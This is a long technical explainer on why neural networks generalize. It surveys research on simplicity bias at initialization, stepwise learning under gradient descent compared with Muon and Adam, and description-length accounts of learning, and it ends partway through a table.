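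Choosing g₁ and g₂ at random maps each of the four possible inputs to a random one of the four pairs that f can read. If f outputs yes for three of those pairs, the chance that all four inputs map to those three is (3/4)^4, or 32%. The machine then always outputs yes, even though f outputs no for the fourth pair. Once a layer gives two inputs the same output, no later layer can give them different outputs.

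Adding one more layer raises the share of "always yes" to 25%, and a second raises it to 31%. With enough layers, nearly every setting gives "always yes" or "always no". Fink finds that added depth also biases the remaining functions exponentially towards simplicity before these two take over, at around 2^k layers for k inputs.

Here, a function counts as simple if its outputs are mostly yes or mostly no. "Copy a" and "exactly one of a and b" each output yes half the time, so they have the same probability in the three-function machine, 4%, though most people would call "copy a" simpler.

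### How strong the bias has to be

Even if each simple function is likelier than each complex one, random weights may still usually give a complex function, because there are so many more of those. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

With α = 1 the two exponentials cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. With α = 0.9, the functions of complexity 100 are together about a thousand times likelier than those of complexity near 0. (The 0.38 fitted in 2018 isn't comparable with this α, because it depends on the scale of the Lempel-Ziv measure.)

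In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether the cancellation matters. Earlier studies had observed the bias but could not change its strength, so some other property of the networks could have explained why they generalized. Mingard and colleagues kept the seven-bit inputs but used ten layers of 40 units with the tanh activation. An activation is the fixed function that each unit applies to its weighted sum, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

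They then varied σ_w, which sets the spread of the initial weights. When σ_w is small, the weighted sums are close to zero, where tanh is almost a straight line, and similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. Physicists call this the ordered regime. In the chaotic regime, σ_w is large, most sums fall on the flat ends of tanh, and the units act like switches. Small differences between inputs then grow with each layer, so similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

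At σ_w = 1, all levels of complexity were almost equally likely. At σ_w = 8, random weights mostly gave complex functions. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times likelier than the average function, but the average probability is 3 × 10^−39, so each would come up only about three times in 10^14 draws.

Next, they trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted every label, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts, using a variant of SGD. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one uniformly does no better than chance. On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ_w = 8 network. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on the most complex ones both did badly. When the σ_w = 1 network failed to learn the target, it usually learned a simpler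 function, while the σ_w = 8 network usually learned a more complex one.

Mingard and colleagues could also predict the complexity of what SGD would find:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

S is a training set of m examples, and ε(K) is the error rate of the best functions of complexity K. The first factor depends only on the architecture and the initial weights, and the second only on the data. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with probability 0.9^64, or about 1 in 850. It would have to be about ten bits simpler than the true function to be an equally likely outcome. The predictions closely matched the results of SGD for three targets and several training-set sizes, which suggests that gradient descent acted much like drawing random weights until the network fits the training set.

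At σ_w = 1, the architecture gives each level of complexity about the same total probability, so the data determine how complex the learned function becomes. There are many more complex functions than simple ones, and the architecture only keeps this from making a complex function more likely.

In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) argues that this balance is a general requirement. If simple functions take the top ranks, a function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K, so Zipf's law gives it a probability of about 2^(−K), the same as α = 1. Mingard reports that the priors of many networks follow Zipf's law and proves that efficient learning requires it, because a flatter prior guarantees some error on new inputs and a steeper one makes many targets too hard to fit.

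### A guarantee that depends on the prior

The classical theorems depend on the capacity of a whole class of functions, which is why they fail for networks that can fit random labels. A theorem by the computer scientist David McAllester uses the prior instead. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. If one then keeps drawing random weights until some draw fits, the expected error is, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, at most

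(ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln m + 1) / m

For an unbiased learner with yes-or-no labels, P(S) is 2^(−m) and the error bound is above 69%, which is worse than guessing. If random weights fit 1,000 examples with probability 2^(−100), and δ is 0.05, the bound is 8.7%. The same architecture can have a good bound on true labels and a useless one on random labels, because P(S) depends on the labels. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the bound for the 128-input network and found it fairly close to the measured error. The theorem covers SGD only if SGD picks each function about as often as random draws would.

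The evidence is less direct for photographs. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the test error rose with σ_w and with depth, as their account predicts. But they couldn't repeat the full prediction, because these systems were too large to calculate the data factor. They also say that their theory addresses why large networks generalize at all and leaves open why some generalize better than others, so it doesn't explain the gap between Inception and the plain network.

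### Which components produce the bias

The chaotic tanh network shows that not every network has a strong enough simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that produce this bias. They took networks with two numerical inputs, set the weights at random, and evaluated each network on a grid of points, which turns its function into a grayscale picture. They then measured the function's complexity in three ways.

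Their first measure breaks the picture into waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave. A smooth gradient scores low and television static scores high. The second does the same with polynomials of increasing order instead of waves. The third is Lempel-Ziv compressibility. The three measures agreed closely, and they gave this picture of common components:

| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
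|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width of the layers | Other activations, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalization | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Networks with ReLU stayed simple at any depth and with weights of any size. Layer normalization rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard mean and spread. This removed the effect of weight size for every activation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the signal can partly bypass the layer. This kept complexity among the lowest levels for every activation.

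Teney and colleagues also built a network that favours no frequency over another, by using the strengths of the waves as its weights. With random weights, its pictures look like static. Gradient descent can train it, but they call it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

A network can also be too biased towards simplicity for its task. In another experiment, networks had to add several whole numbers, divide the sum by M, and output whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. The smaller M is, the more often the answer flips as the sum grows. A ReLU network fitted the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but did well on new inputs only for M = 10. Some networks with other activations did well on all three once the experimenters tuned the size of the signals entering each activation. The best size increased as the task got harder. Some activations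 failed at every setting, so matching the complexity of the target doesn't guarantee that a network will do well on new inputs.

If the bias depends on a few components, people chose it when they chose those components, knowingly or not. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU and residual connections became popular because researchers kept what worked on real data.

### Untrained transformers

In transformers, residual connections and layer normalization favour simple functions, while attention favours complex ones by multiplying internal signals together. On balance, transformers seem to favour simplicity. Teney and colleagues found that 100-token sequences generated by untrained copies of GPT-2 were quite compressible. Replacing the model's activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex.

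In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. They measured sensitivity, the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output. A constant function has a sensitivity of 0, parity has 1, and a typical random function has about 1/2. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers gave far more low-sensitivity functions than LSTMs did. Training doesn't normally start from such weights, though. With a standard initialization, both designs had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only modestly lower. After both had been trained until they memorized 1,000 random labels, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

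An untrained transformer can come close to a constant function. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random sequences to untrained models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. One GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token for 10.2% of the sequences, and a copy with another random seed most often predicted a different token. They traced this to activation functions that treat positive and negative numbers differently. After one simplified layer with ReLU, two unrelated inputs have an expected similarity of 1/π, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing in the same direction. The similarity approaches 1 as layers are added, while with tanh it stays at 0. Attention amplifies the effect by averaging over tokens, but doesn't create it. In a small Llama-style model, the most frequently predicted token accounted for less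 than 0.1% of predictions, so the size of this bias depends heavily on the design.

A bias towards simple functions can help or hurt a trained transformer. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings in which some input bits had been flipped at random, then tested them on clean strings. The best guess from a noisy string is roughly a majority vote over the function's values on the strings it might have been, which smooths away fine detail in the function. Smoothing doesn't change parity or the majority function on an odd number of bits, and transformers learned these functions much better than LSTMs did. For random functions of a few bits, the smoothed function is usually simpler than the true one, and transformers did almost as well as possible on noisy strings but got clean ones wrong.

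Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with plain fully connected networks on the parity of a hidden half of d bits, with some of the labels flipped. The transformers coped better with wrong labels but had more trouble as d grew. With 80,000 clean examples and 10,000 training steps, the plain network learned the rule up to d = 22, while the transformer did no better than chance at d = 18, even on its training set. With ten times as many steps, the transformer learned d = 18 perfectly, so part of the difference is training speed. The transformer also had about 35 times as many weights, and Paren trained it with weight decay and dropout, which reduce overfitting and were not used on the plain network. These differences could explain some of its tolerance for wrong labels.

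One of Paren's results is evidence against equating simplicity with low sensitivity. Both designs learned the parity of 8 hidden bits out of 16 from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible strings. That function has a sensitivity of 8/16, the same as a typical random function, but a very short program can compute it. A preference for low sensitivity can't explain why the networks learned this function rather than one of the countless others that fit the training data.

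### Whether the bias survives training

A prior at initialization might not matter if training erases it. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* with ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections, on CIFAR-10. They varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5 and compared final test accuracies. With plain SGD at a learning rate (step size) of 0.001 and 128 images per step, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, though every network had fitted more than 99.5% of its training images. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 left the spread almost unchanged.

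Other procedures depended much less on the starting scale. These are the gaps between the best and the worst scale, in percentage points of test accuracy:

| Training procedure | 16 images per step | 128 images per step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
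| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

A well-tuned standard recipe with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images had a gap of 0.0 and the study's highest accuracy, 94.2%.

A network with two weights, which outputs a·b·x, shows why SGD with a small learning rate preserves the influence of its initial weights. With infinitely small gradient steps, a² − b² keeps its initial value. Each finite step of size η changes it only at order η², so the change accumulates slowly when η is small. A penalty on large weights shrinks it at a rate proportional to η, and Adam's separate step size for each weight also changes it at order η. This is why 5,000 passes through the data at a tiny learning rate can erase less of the initial weights' influence than 300 passes at a larger one.

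Das and colleagues conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularization accumulated during training, not from the parameter-function map at initialization. This conclusion is stronger than their experiment supports, because they varied the scale of the weights but used the same kind of network in every run. Their ResNets also contain batch normalization, which rescales internal signals much as layer normalization does. Since layer normalization removed the effect of weight size on complexity in Teney's untrained networks, changing the initial scale here may have barely changed the prior over functions and mostly changed how fast training moved the weights.

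The map from weights to functions applies to every setting of the weights, including the one where training stops, so its effect doesn't depend on the network retaining anything from initialization. Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and the trained network didn't end up complex. They conclude that the architecture shapes both the untrained and the trained network, and that the simplicity of the untrained network doesn't cause the simplicity of the trained one.

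Some traces of a model's random initial weights survive training. Li and colleagues report that they can use initial token preferences to tell apart language models that differ only in their random seed, even after extensive training. Such a trace identifies the seed but may not affect how well the model generalizes.

Das and colleagues show that the bias in what a network learns comes from how the optimizer moves the weights as well as from the architecture's prior. When they replaced SGD with Adam and kept the same images, network and learning rate, the gap fell from 26.5 points to 4.3.

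## The case that the optimizer adds complexity step by step

A network whose weights are all close to zero outputs roughly zero for every input, which is about the simplest function there is. Supporters of the optimizer account argue that gradient descent adds structure from there one piece at a time, starting with the pieces that reduce the training error most, and that training ends before it adds those that reduce it least. On this account, even a network with a billion weights can compute a simple function, because the function's complexity depends on how long the network has been trained.

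The optimizer's code is too short to supply much content, but it can affect how much of the data's content gets into the weights, and in what order.

### Learning a strength of 4 before a strength of 1

The simplest network that learns in steps has two layers and no activation function. It multiplies the input x by a matrix U and the result by a matrix V, so its output is VUx. A single matrix W = VU would compute the same function, but training two matrices goes very differently from training one.

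Any matrix is a sum of components. Each component measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a strength, and adds it to the output along another direction. The strengths are the matrix's singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank. Rank is one measure of complexity because a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix generally takes a million numbers to write down, but only about 2,000 if its rank is 1.

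Suppose the correct matrix has two components, with strengths 4 and 1. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, restate a solution for such networks that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found in 2014. It assumes infinitely small gradient steps, uncorrelated input coordinates with equal variance, and small initial weights that already line up with the components. Each component's current strength σ then grows towards its final strength s independently of the others:

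dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor (s − σ) is the remaining error. The factor σ appears because the gradient for U contains V and the gradient for V contains U, so while both matrices are tiny, both change slowly. If σ₀ is the starting strength, the solution is

σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

With σ₀ = 0.001, the component of strength 4 reaches half its final strength at t = 1.04, and the component of strength 1 does so at t = 3.45. At t = 1.61, the stronger one has reached 99% of its final strength and the weaker one only 2%. The loss starts at 8.5, drops to about 0.5, stays there for a while, and then drops to 0.

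The loss curve is flat near saddles, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. One saddle has every weight at zero, and a network that has learned the stronger component but almost nothing of the weaker one is close to another. The wait before a component is learned is proportional to 1/s times a logarithm that depends on the starting strength. Making σ₀ a thousand times smaller adds 0.9 to the wait for the stronger component and 3.5 to the wait for the weaker one, so smaller initial weights separate the steps more clearly.

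If training stops at t = 1.61, the function has almost exactly rank 1, however large the matrices are. If the data contained hundreds of components, the network would learn them from strongest to weakest, so its rank would grow as it trained. Stopping early would also leave out noise, provided the noise was in the weak components.

Gradient descent produces these steps only when the architecture multiplies weights together. If a single matrix W replaces VU, the equation becomes dσ/dt = s − σ, and both components reach any given fraction of their final strength at the same time.

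### Saddles in other architectures

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this account beyond linear networks. It treats a layer as a sum of units, which are neurons in a fully connected layer, kernels (small filters) in a convolutional layer, or heads (parallel attention operations) in an attention layer.

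Wide networks contain the saddles of narrow ones. Suppose we train a network with one unit until its loss stops falling, then add a second unit with all its weights at zero. In most of these architectures, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. But two units can usually fit the data better than one, so the loss can now decrease in some direction, and the point where training stopped has become a saddle.

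An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that gradient descent never leaves if it starts there. Two neurons with identical weights get identical gradients and stay identical, so the network behaves as if it had one fewer neuron. A neuron with all its weights at zero usually stays at zero. In a ReLU network, if two neurons have proportional weights, those weights stay proportional.

Random initial weights never lie exactly on such a manifold, but they can be close to one. Training then follows a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. It passes near a saddle, where the gradient is small and the loss hardly changes. Eventually it moves away along a manifold with one more effective unit, the loss drops quickly, and the network comes close to the next saddle.

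"Simple" here means that a network of the same architecture could compute the function with few units. A simple function has low rank in a linear network, few kinks in a ReLU network, few kernels in a convolutional network and few heads in an attention model. By this measure, a single large head filled with random numbers is simple, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is high.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham find two reasons why training stays near these manifolds. In linear networks, the strongest direction in the data grows fastest in all units at once, which gives low-rank weights. In a simplified form of attention, a unit's weight v grows at a rate of roughly v², so small initial differences between units become large. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the second is still below 0.04 when the first reaches 1. This gives sparse weights, with a few active heads and the rest near zero.

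The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding units had little effect on the flat stretches in a linear network's training. It shortened those in the attention model's training, because with more units, the largest random starting values lie closer together. When all components of the data had the same strength, the linear network learned them in a single step, while the attention model still learned in stages.

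The theory assumes infinitely small gradient steps and initial weights close to a manifold with too few effective units to fit the data. Larger random initial weights shorten the flat stretches, though at intermediate scales the functions still become more complex in roughly the same order. The saddles and manifolds exist at any depth, but the derivation of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks. Tanh networks probably don't follow the pattern in general, because proportional neurons don't stay proportional.

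Two other papers study the first saddle in deeper networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that along the best escape route, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. That is a factor of 2 at layer 16, so the bias towards low rank may be mild. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates the length of the first flat stretch for smooth activations. The length depends on how many layers start with small weights. With four such layers, making those weights ten times smaller makes that stretch about a hundred times longer.

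Rawal and DeWeese also found that a network does not always learn features one at a time. A network with a single output number learns several features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle, in proportions that the data determine in advance.

### An optimizer that learns everything at once

If stepwise growth keeps trained networks simple, an optimizer without it should find more complex functions with the same architecture and data. Muon, an optimizer from 2024, can be used to test this. The gradient for a weight matrix is also a matrix, and Muon sets all its nonzero singular values to approximately 1 before taking a step. A direction that barely affects the loss therefore gets about as large a step as the steepest one.

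For their theory, Dragutinović and colleagues use a simplified Muon that equalizes the singular values exactly and leaves out momentum, the averaging of recent gradients. Starting from almost zero, each component of the two-layer linear network then follows

σ(t) = min(t², s)

Both components reach strength 1 at t = 1. The weaker one is then complete, and the stronger one keeps growing until it reaches 4 at t = 2. (The time units aren't comparable with those of gradient descent.) *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) also found that the weakest components finish first. The network has rank 2 from the start, so stopping early no longer gives a function of lower rank.

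### Which optimizer copes better with a misleading feature

Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, with SGD and with Muon. Each image had one extra bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. On test images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the SGD network's answers matched the handwriting more often than the pixel, while the Muon network's answers matched the pixel more often. Both networks had learned both features, since a linear classifier could recover either one from the last hidden layer.

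By most measures SGD learned the more complicated feature here, because checking ten pixel positions takes a much shorter program than recognizing handwriting. The linear theory suggests this happened because the handwriting was the stronger signal, like the component of strength 4. The experimenters then made the pixel brighter and compared the best accuracy each network reached on plain digits. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and Muon did better when it was bright, so learning the strongest feature first helps only if that feature is the right one.

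This may explain why earlier work favored the other side. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SGD with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If Adam doesn't average over time, every weight moves by the same amount per step, so weak features can grow as fast as strong ones.

In one test, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. The colors were swapped at test time. Another test used "dominoes", with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the combination of digit and photograph it classifies worst.

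| Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with patch colors swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Agreement with a linear model on the same images | 95.5% | 84% |
| Worst-group accuracy on dominoes | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| The same, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.04% | 84.66% |

Vasudeva and colleagues also proved that when two-layer ReLU networks are trained on artificial clusters of points where the best boundary between the classes is bent, gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while a simplified Adam learns a bent one. In their simulation, the bent boundary improved accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points. They note that richer features aren't always preferable, and that a bias towards simple ones can help on new data from the same source.

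The results are compatible if the colored patch and the domino digits were strong features, like the bright pixel. With the faint pixel, Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam did worse than SGD too. So neither optimizer is generally more robust to misleading features, and predicting which will do better requires knowing how strong the misleading feature is.

### When the data have a shared rule

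The clearest argument for stepwise learning comes from a task that a network can solve either with one shared rule or by memorizing separate cases. Dragutinović and colleagues used a linear network with seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a system that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to map each number to a fixed output vector. Each domain had its own input or output layer, but every input passed through the same 64-by-64 matrix.

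There are 49 pairs of input and output domains, and training covered 14 of them. SGD learned a shared matrix of approximately rank 4, which is all that is needed for the four numbers, and the network gave correct answers on the 35 pairs left out of training. Simplified Muon also reached zero training loss, but its matrix had a much higher effective rank, and the network memorized the 14 pairs and did badly on the others.

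Under gradient descent, a component that serves many pairs gets a gradient from all of them, so it grows faster than a component that serves only one. The shared solution therefore fits the data before the separate ones have grown. Equalizing the singular values removes this advantage. Both runs used the same architecture and data, so a prior over functions can't by itself explain why only one network generalized.

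The transformer version of the test used the numbers 1 to 8 arranged in a circle. A sequence with a skip of 2 runs 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 and so on, and a skip of −2 runs backwards. A small two-layer transformer was trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and then had to continue sequences with a skip of −2. When trained with SGD, it continued them nearly as well as sequences with a skip of 2. It did poorly when trained with Muon, and it also failed with Adam.

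This result is fragile. SGD also failed on the unseen skip when the experimenters used cross-entropy (the −ln(p) loss that microgpt uses), added layer normalization or feed-forward layers, or made the attention heads smaller. Most language models use cross-entropy, feed-forward layers and some form of normalization, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

A follow-up experiment gives more direct support to the idea that the order of learning matters. Dragutinović and colleagues trained the transformer with AdamW but released its weights one head at a time, and row by row within each head. The transformer did better on the unseen skip than with ordinary AdamW, though the result varied a lot with the learning rate. Presenting the skips in a gradual order when training with Muon didn't help.

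### What happens in large models

All of these experiments were small enough to finish in minutes on one graphics processor. DeepSeek trained the far larger V4-Pro with Muon, citing faster convergence and more stable training. V4-Pro is plainly good at much more than its training text, which it shouldn't be if good generalization required the slow steps of gradient descent.

A direct comparison at that scale isn't currently possible. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves SGD out of its language experiments because SGD doesn't train GPT-style models effectively. It compares Muon with Adam on models of 124 million and 354 million weights. The models trained with Muon were better at predicting text with typing errors and did better after further training on instructions.

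They measured complexity by effective rank, which counts how many directions a matrix really uses:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

A matrix with singular values 4 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.25, and one with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2. In the smaller language model, the effective rank of the internal signals averaged 11.12 across layers with Adam and 16.00 with Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports a similar difference, using a related measure, in the attention weights of a model trained with nanochat. Muon's solutions seem more complex in this sense, and in these tests they were also better.

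SGD doesn't always give the simplest networks. In a small image transformer, the average effective rank was 1.86 with Adam, 3.39 with SGD and 6.88 with Muon.

Muon may do well on language partly because a language model has to store so many facts. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified attention model that learns facts such as "the capital of France is Paris". When there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often than each relation. Gradient descent then learns what the relation implies before what the subject implies, and the ratio of the two learning times grows as √(S/R), for S subjects and R relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, that ratio is about 2. With simplified Muon, it stays close to 1 however many subjects there are. A correct answer needs both parts, so learning one early doesn't help. They regard this as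 consistent with the failures on the routing task, where success meant handling new combinations of domains.

A network still learns patterns faster than noise when the optimizer equalizes the singular values. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) describes a test of three optimizers on ordinary text and on corrupted text that a model could only learn by rote. With all three, models memorized the ordinary text much faster than the corrupted text, though models trained with Muon began to memorize the corrupted text earlier than the others.

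Muon may also learn in steps when its gradients are noisy. In practice, each update uses a small random batch of examples, and smaller batches give noisier gradients. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) showed that this noise restores some of the ordering. Without noise, simplified Muon moves a component by +1 whether its remaining error is 4 or 1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the error before Muon takes the sign makes the average movement 0.31 for an error of 4 and 0.08 for an error of 1, which is close to the 4-to-1 ratio of ordinary gradient descent.

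With strong noise, the average growth of a component in a two-layer linear network follows

dσ/dt = √σ (s − σ)

up to a rescaling of time. The stronger component now finishes first, but the steps overlap heavily. From the same start of 0.001, the weaker component is already past 80% of its final strength when the stronger one reaches 99%, whereas under gradient descent it was at 2%. Adding layers separates the two further, and the equation for a very deep network approaches the one for gradient descent on two layers.

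Jacobs and Burkholz looked for the effect in larger networks by changing the batch size. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave weights of lower effective rank, and the effective rank of the matrix used to compare image patches rose by roughly 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. In a Llama model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when the learning rate also increased. Large training runs use large batches, which average out much of the noise, so this mechanism may have little influence on a model like V4-Pro.

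## The case that learning is compression

A function with low rank, few active heads or a high probability under random weights usually takes fewer bits to describe. Supporters of the compression account think description length is what matters, and that a network generalizes when it takes far fewer bits to describe the network plus the data given the network than to describe the data alone, however many weights the network has.

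The idea is older than deep learning. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by running every program that reproduces it so far and giving a program of K bits the weight 2^(−K). No computer can do this, because some programs never stop and no general method can tell which. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, from 1978, is a related but usable method that compares only the models in a chosen family.

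Goldblum and colleagues applied this to deep learning in 2023. They argued that the "no free lunch" theorems matter little in practice because the theorems average over all possible functions, nearly all of which are incompressible, whereas real data are highly compressible and neural networks favor compressible functions. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson recommends using very flexible models with a mild preference for simple functions, rather than keeping models small.

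Compression can be lossy or lossless. *i am, myself, a lossy compression* (Conklin, 2026) compares a language model to a JPEG image, which discards detail that viewers won't miss. The weights alone are lossy in this way. The codes in this section are lossless because they also include the bits needed to correct whatever the model gets wrong.

### Why the weight file is the wrong thing to count

Suppose a receiver already has the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and a sender wants to transmit the labels. Writing them out takes about 166,000 bits, as many as random labels would. The sender could instead transmit a trained network that predicts the labels. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, report that one such network takes more than 428 million bits at 32 bits per weight, about 2,500 times as many as the labels. Pruning and rounding the weights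 of a similar network still left more than 14 million bits. By this count the networks don't compress the labels, yet they classify about 93% of new images correctly.

If the receiver also has the training code and the seed, K(weights) is at most the 166,000 bits needed to encode the labels. The rest of the file is redundant. For example, the seed reproduces all the random starting values. The order of the 1,000 neurons in a layer also takes up about 8,500 bits per layer, even though reordering them doesn't change the function.

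### Encoding data with a model that is still learning

Prequential coding does better than this ceiling without transmitting any weights. For the bent coin that came up heads 900 times in 1,000 flips, the sender and receiver agree that after h heads in n flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The first flip is therefore given a probability of 1/2 and takes 1 bit to send. Both of them update the probability after every flip, and soon heads takes about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.3.

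The total is 474.4 bits. Someone who knew from the start that the coin lands heads nine times in ten would need 469.0. So learning the coin's bias took 5.4 bits, about half as many as stating the pattern separately.

Blier and Ollivier do the same with a network:

1. The sender and receiver agree on the architecture, the optimizer, the seed and a rule for when to stop training.
2. The sender transmits a first block of labels at log₂ 10 bits each.
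3. Both train the network on that block and end up with identical weights.
4. The sender encodes each label in the next block with −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability their network gives to the correct label.
5. Both retrain on all the labels so far and go on to the next block.

At the end, the receiver has every label and can train the final network. If pᵢ stands for the predictions of the network trained on the examples before example i, the total cost is

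L_preq = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

These are the costs for CIFAR-10. The three rows with "more than" count only the weights and leave out the labels' cost given the weights:

| Method | Bits | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels written out | 166,000 | 10% (guessing) |
| Weights at 32 bits each | more than 428 million | 92.9% |
| Pruned and rounded weights | more than 14 million | 93.3% |
| Training restricted to 2,900 adjustable numbers | more than 92,800 | 70% |
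| Variational code | 89,000 | under 67% |
| Prequential code | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The network in the last row therefore holds at most 45,300 bits beyond the images, the code and the seed. A network that has memorized random labels for the same images holds at least 166,000 bits. The two weight files can be the same size, so counting weights would not reveal this difference.

The variational code encodes each weight only as precisely as needed, and training with it minimizes the description length directly. Yet it needed almost twice as many bits as ordinary training with prequential coding. Blier and Ollivier call this an open problem.

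Prequential coding has its own weakness, since a large network predicts badly when it has seen very few examples. The best network needed about 1,000 labels before it encoded new ones in fewer bits than uniform guessing, and about 5,000 before its total was also lower. Switching between models during encoding reduces the number of extra bits used early on.

To find the network's share of the total, subtract the bits that the finished network would need for the same data:

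absorbed bits = Σ [log₂ p_final(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

This is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final value, when loss is plotted against the number of examples seen. The area is zero for random data, because the loss on new examples never falls. It is small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once and then stays flat. It is large only when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

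The result depends on which final loss one subtracts. With random labels, the finished network's loss on its own training set is close to zero, so subtracting that loss gives at least 166,000 absorbed bits. Its loss on new examples is no better than guessing, and subtracting that gives zero or less. Unlike the first figure, the second excludes memorized labels, because it counts only what helps with new data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss on new data. For a language model that reads each text once, the two losses are nearly the same.

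### How much a trillion tokens leave in a network

Nobody needs to retrain a language model thousands of times to estimate this area, because its loss follows a fairly regular curve. For a network with N weights trained on D tokens, the usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and N₀, D₀, α and β are constants fitted to many training runs. Finzi and colleagues treat this as the loss curve of a single run and calculate the area above its end point. E and the term with N are the same at every point on the curve, so they cancel, leaving

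∫₀ᴰ [(D₀/u)^β − (D₀/D)^β] du = β/(1−β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

The best-known constants come from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted them in 2022 for their Chinchilla model. Their fit has E = 1.69, β = 0.28 and D₀^β = 411, with the loss in nats per token. For D = 10¹² tokens,

0.28/0.72 × 411 × (10¹²)^0.72 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰ nats ≈ 10¹¹ bits

That is about 13 gigabytes. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same runs in 2024 and got β = 0.37 and D₀^β = 2,085, which give about 7 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 9 gigabytes. So the estimate doesn't depend much on the fit.

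A network of 50 billion weights is about the right size for a trillion tokens by Hoffmann's rule of roughly 20 tokens per weight. This is how the quantities compare for such a network:

| Quantity | Bits | Size |
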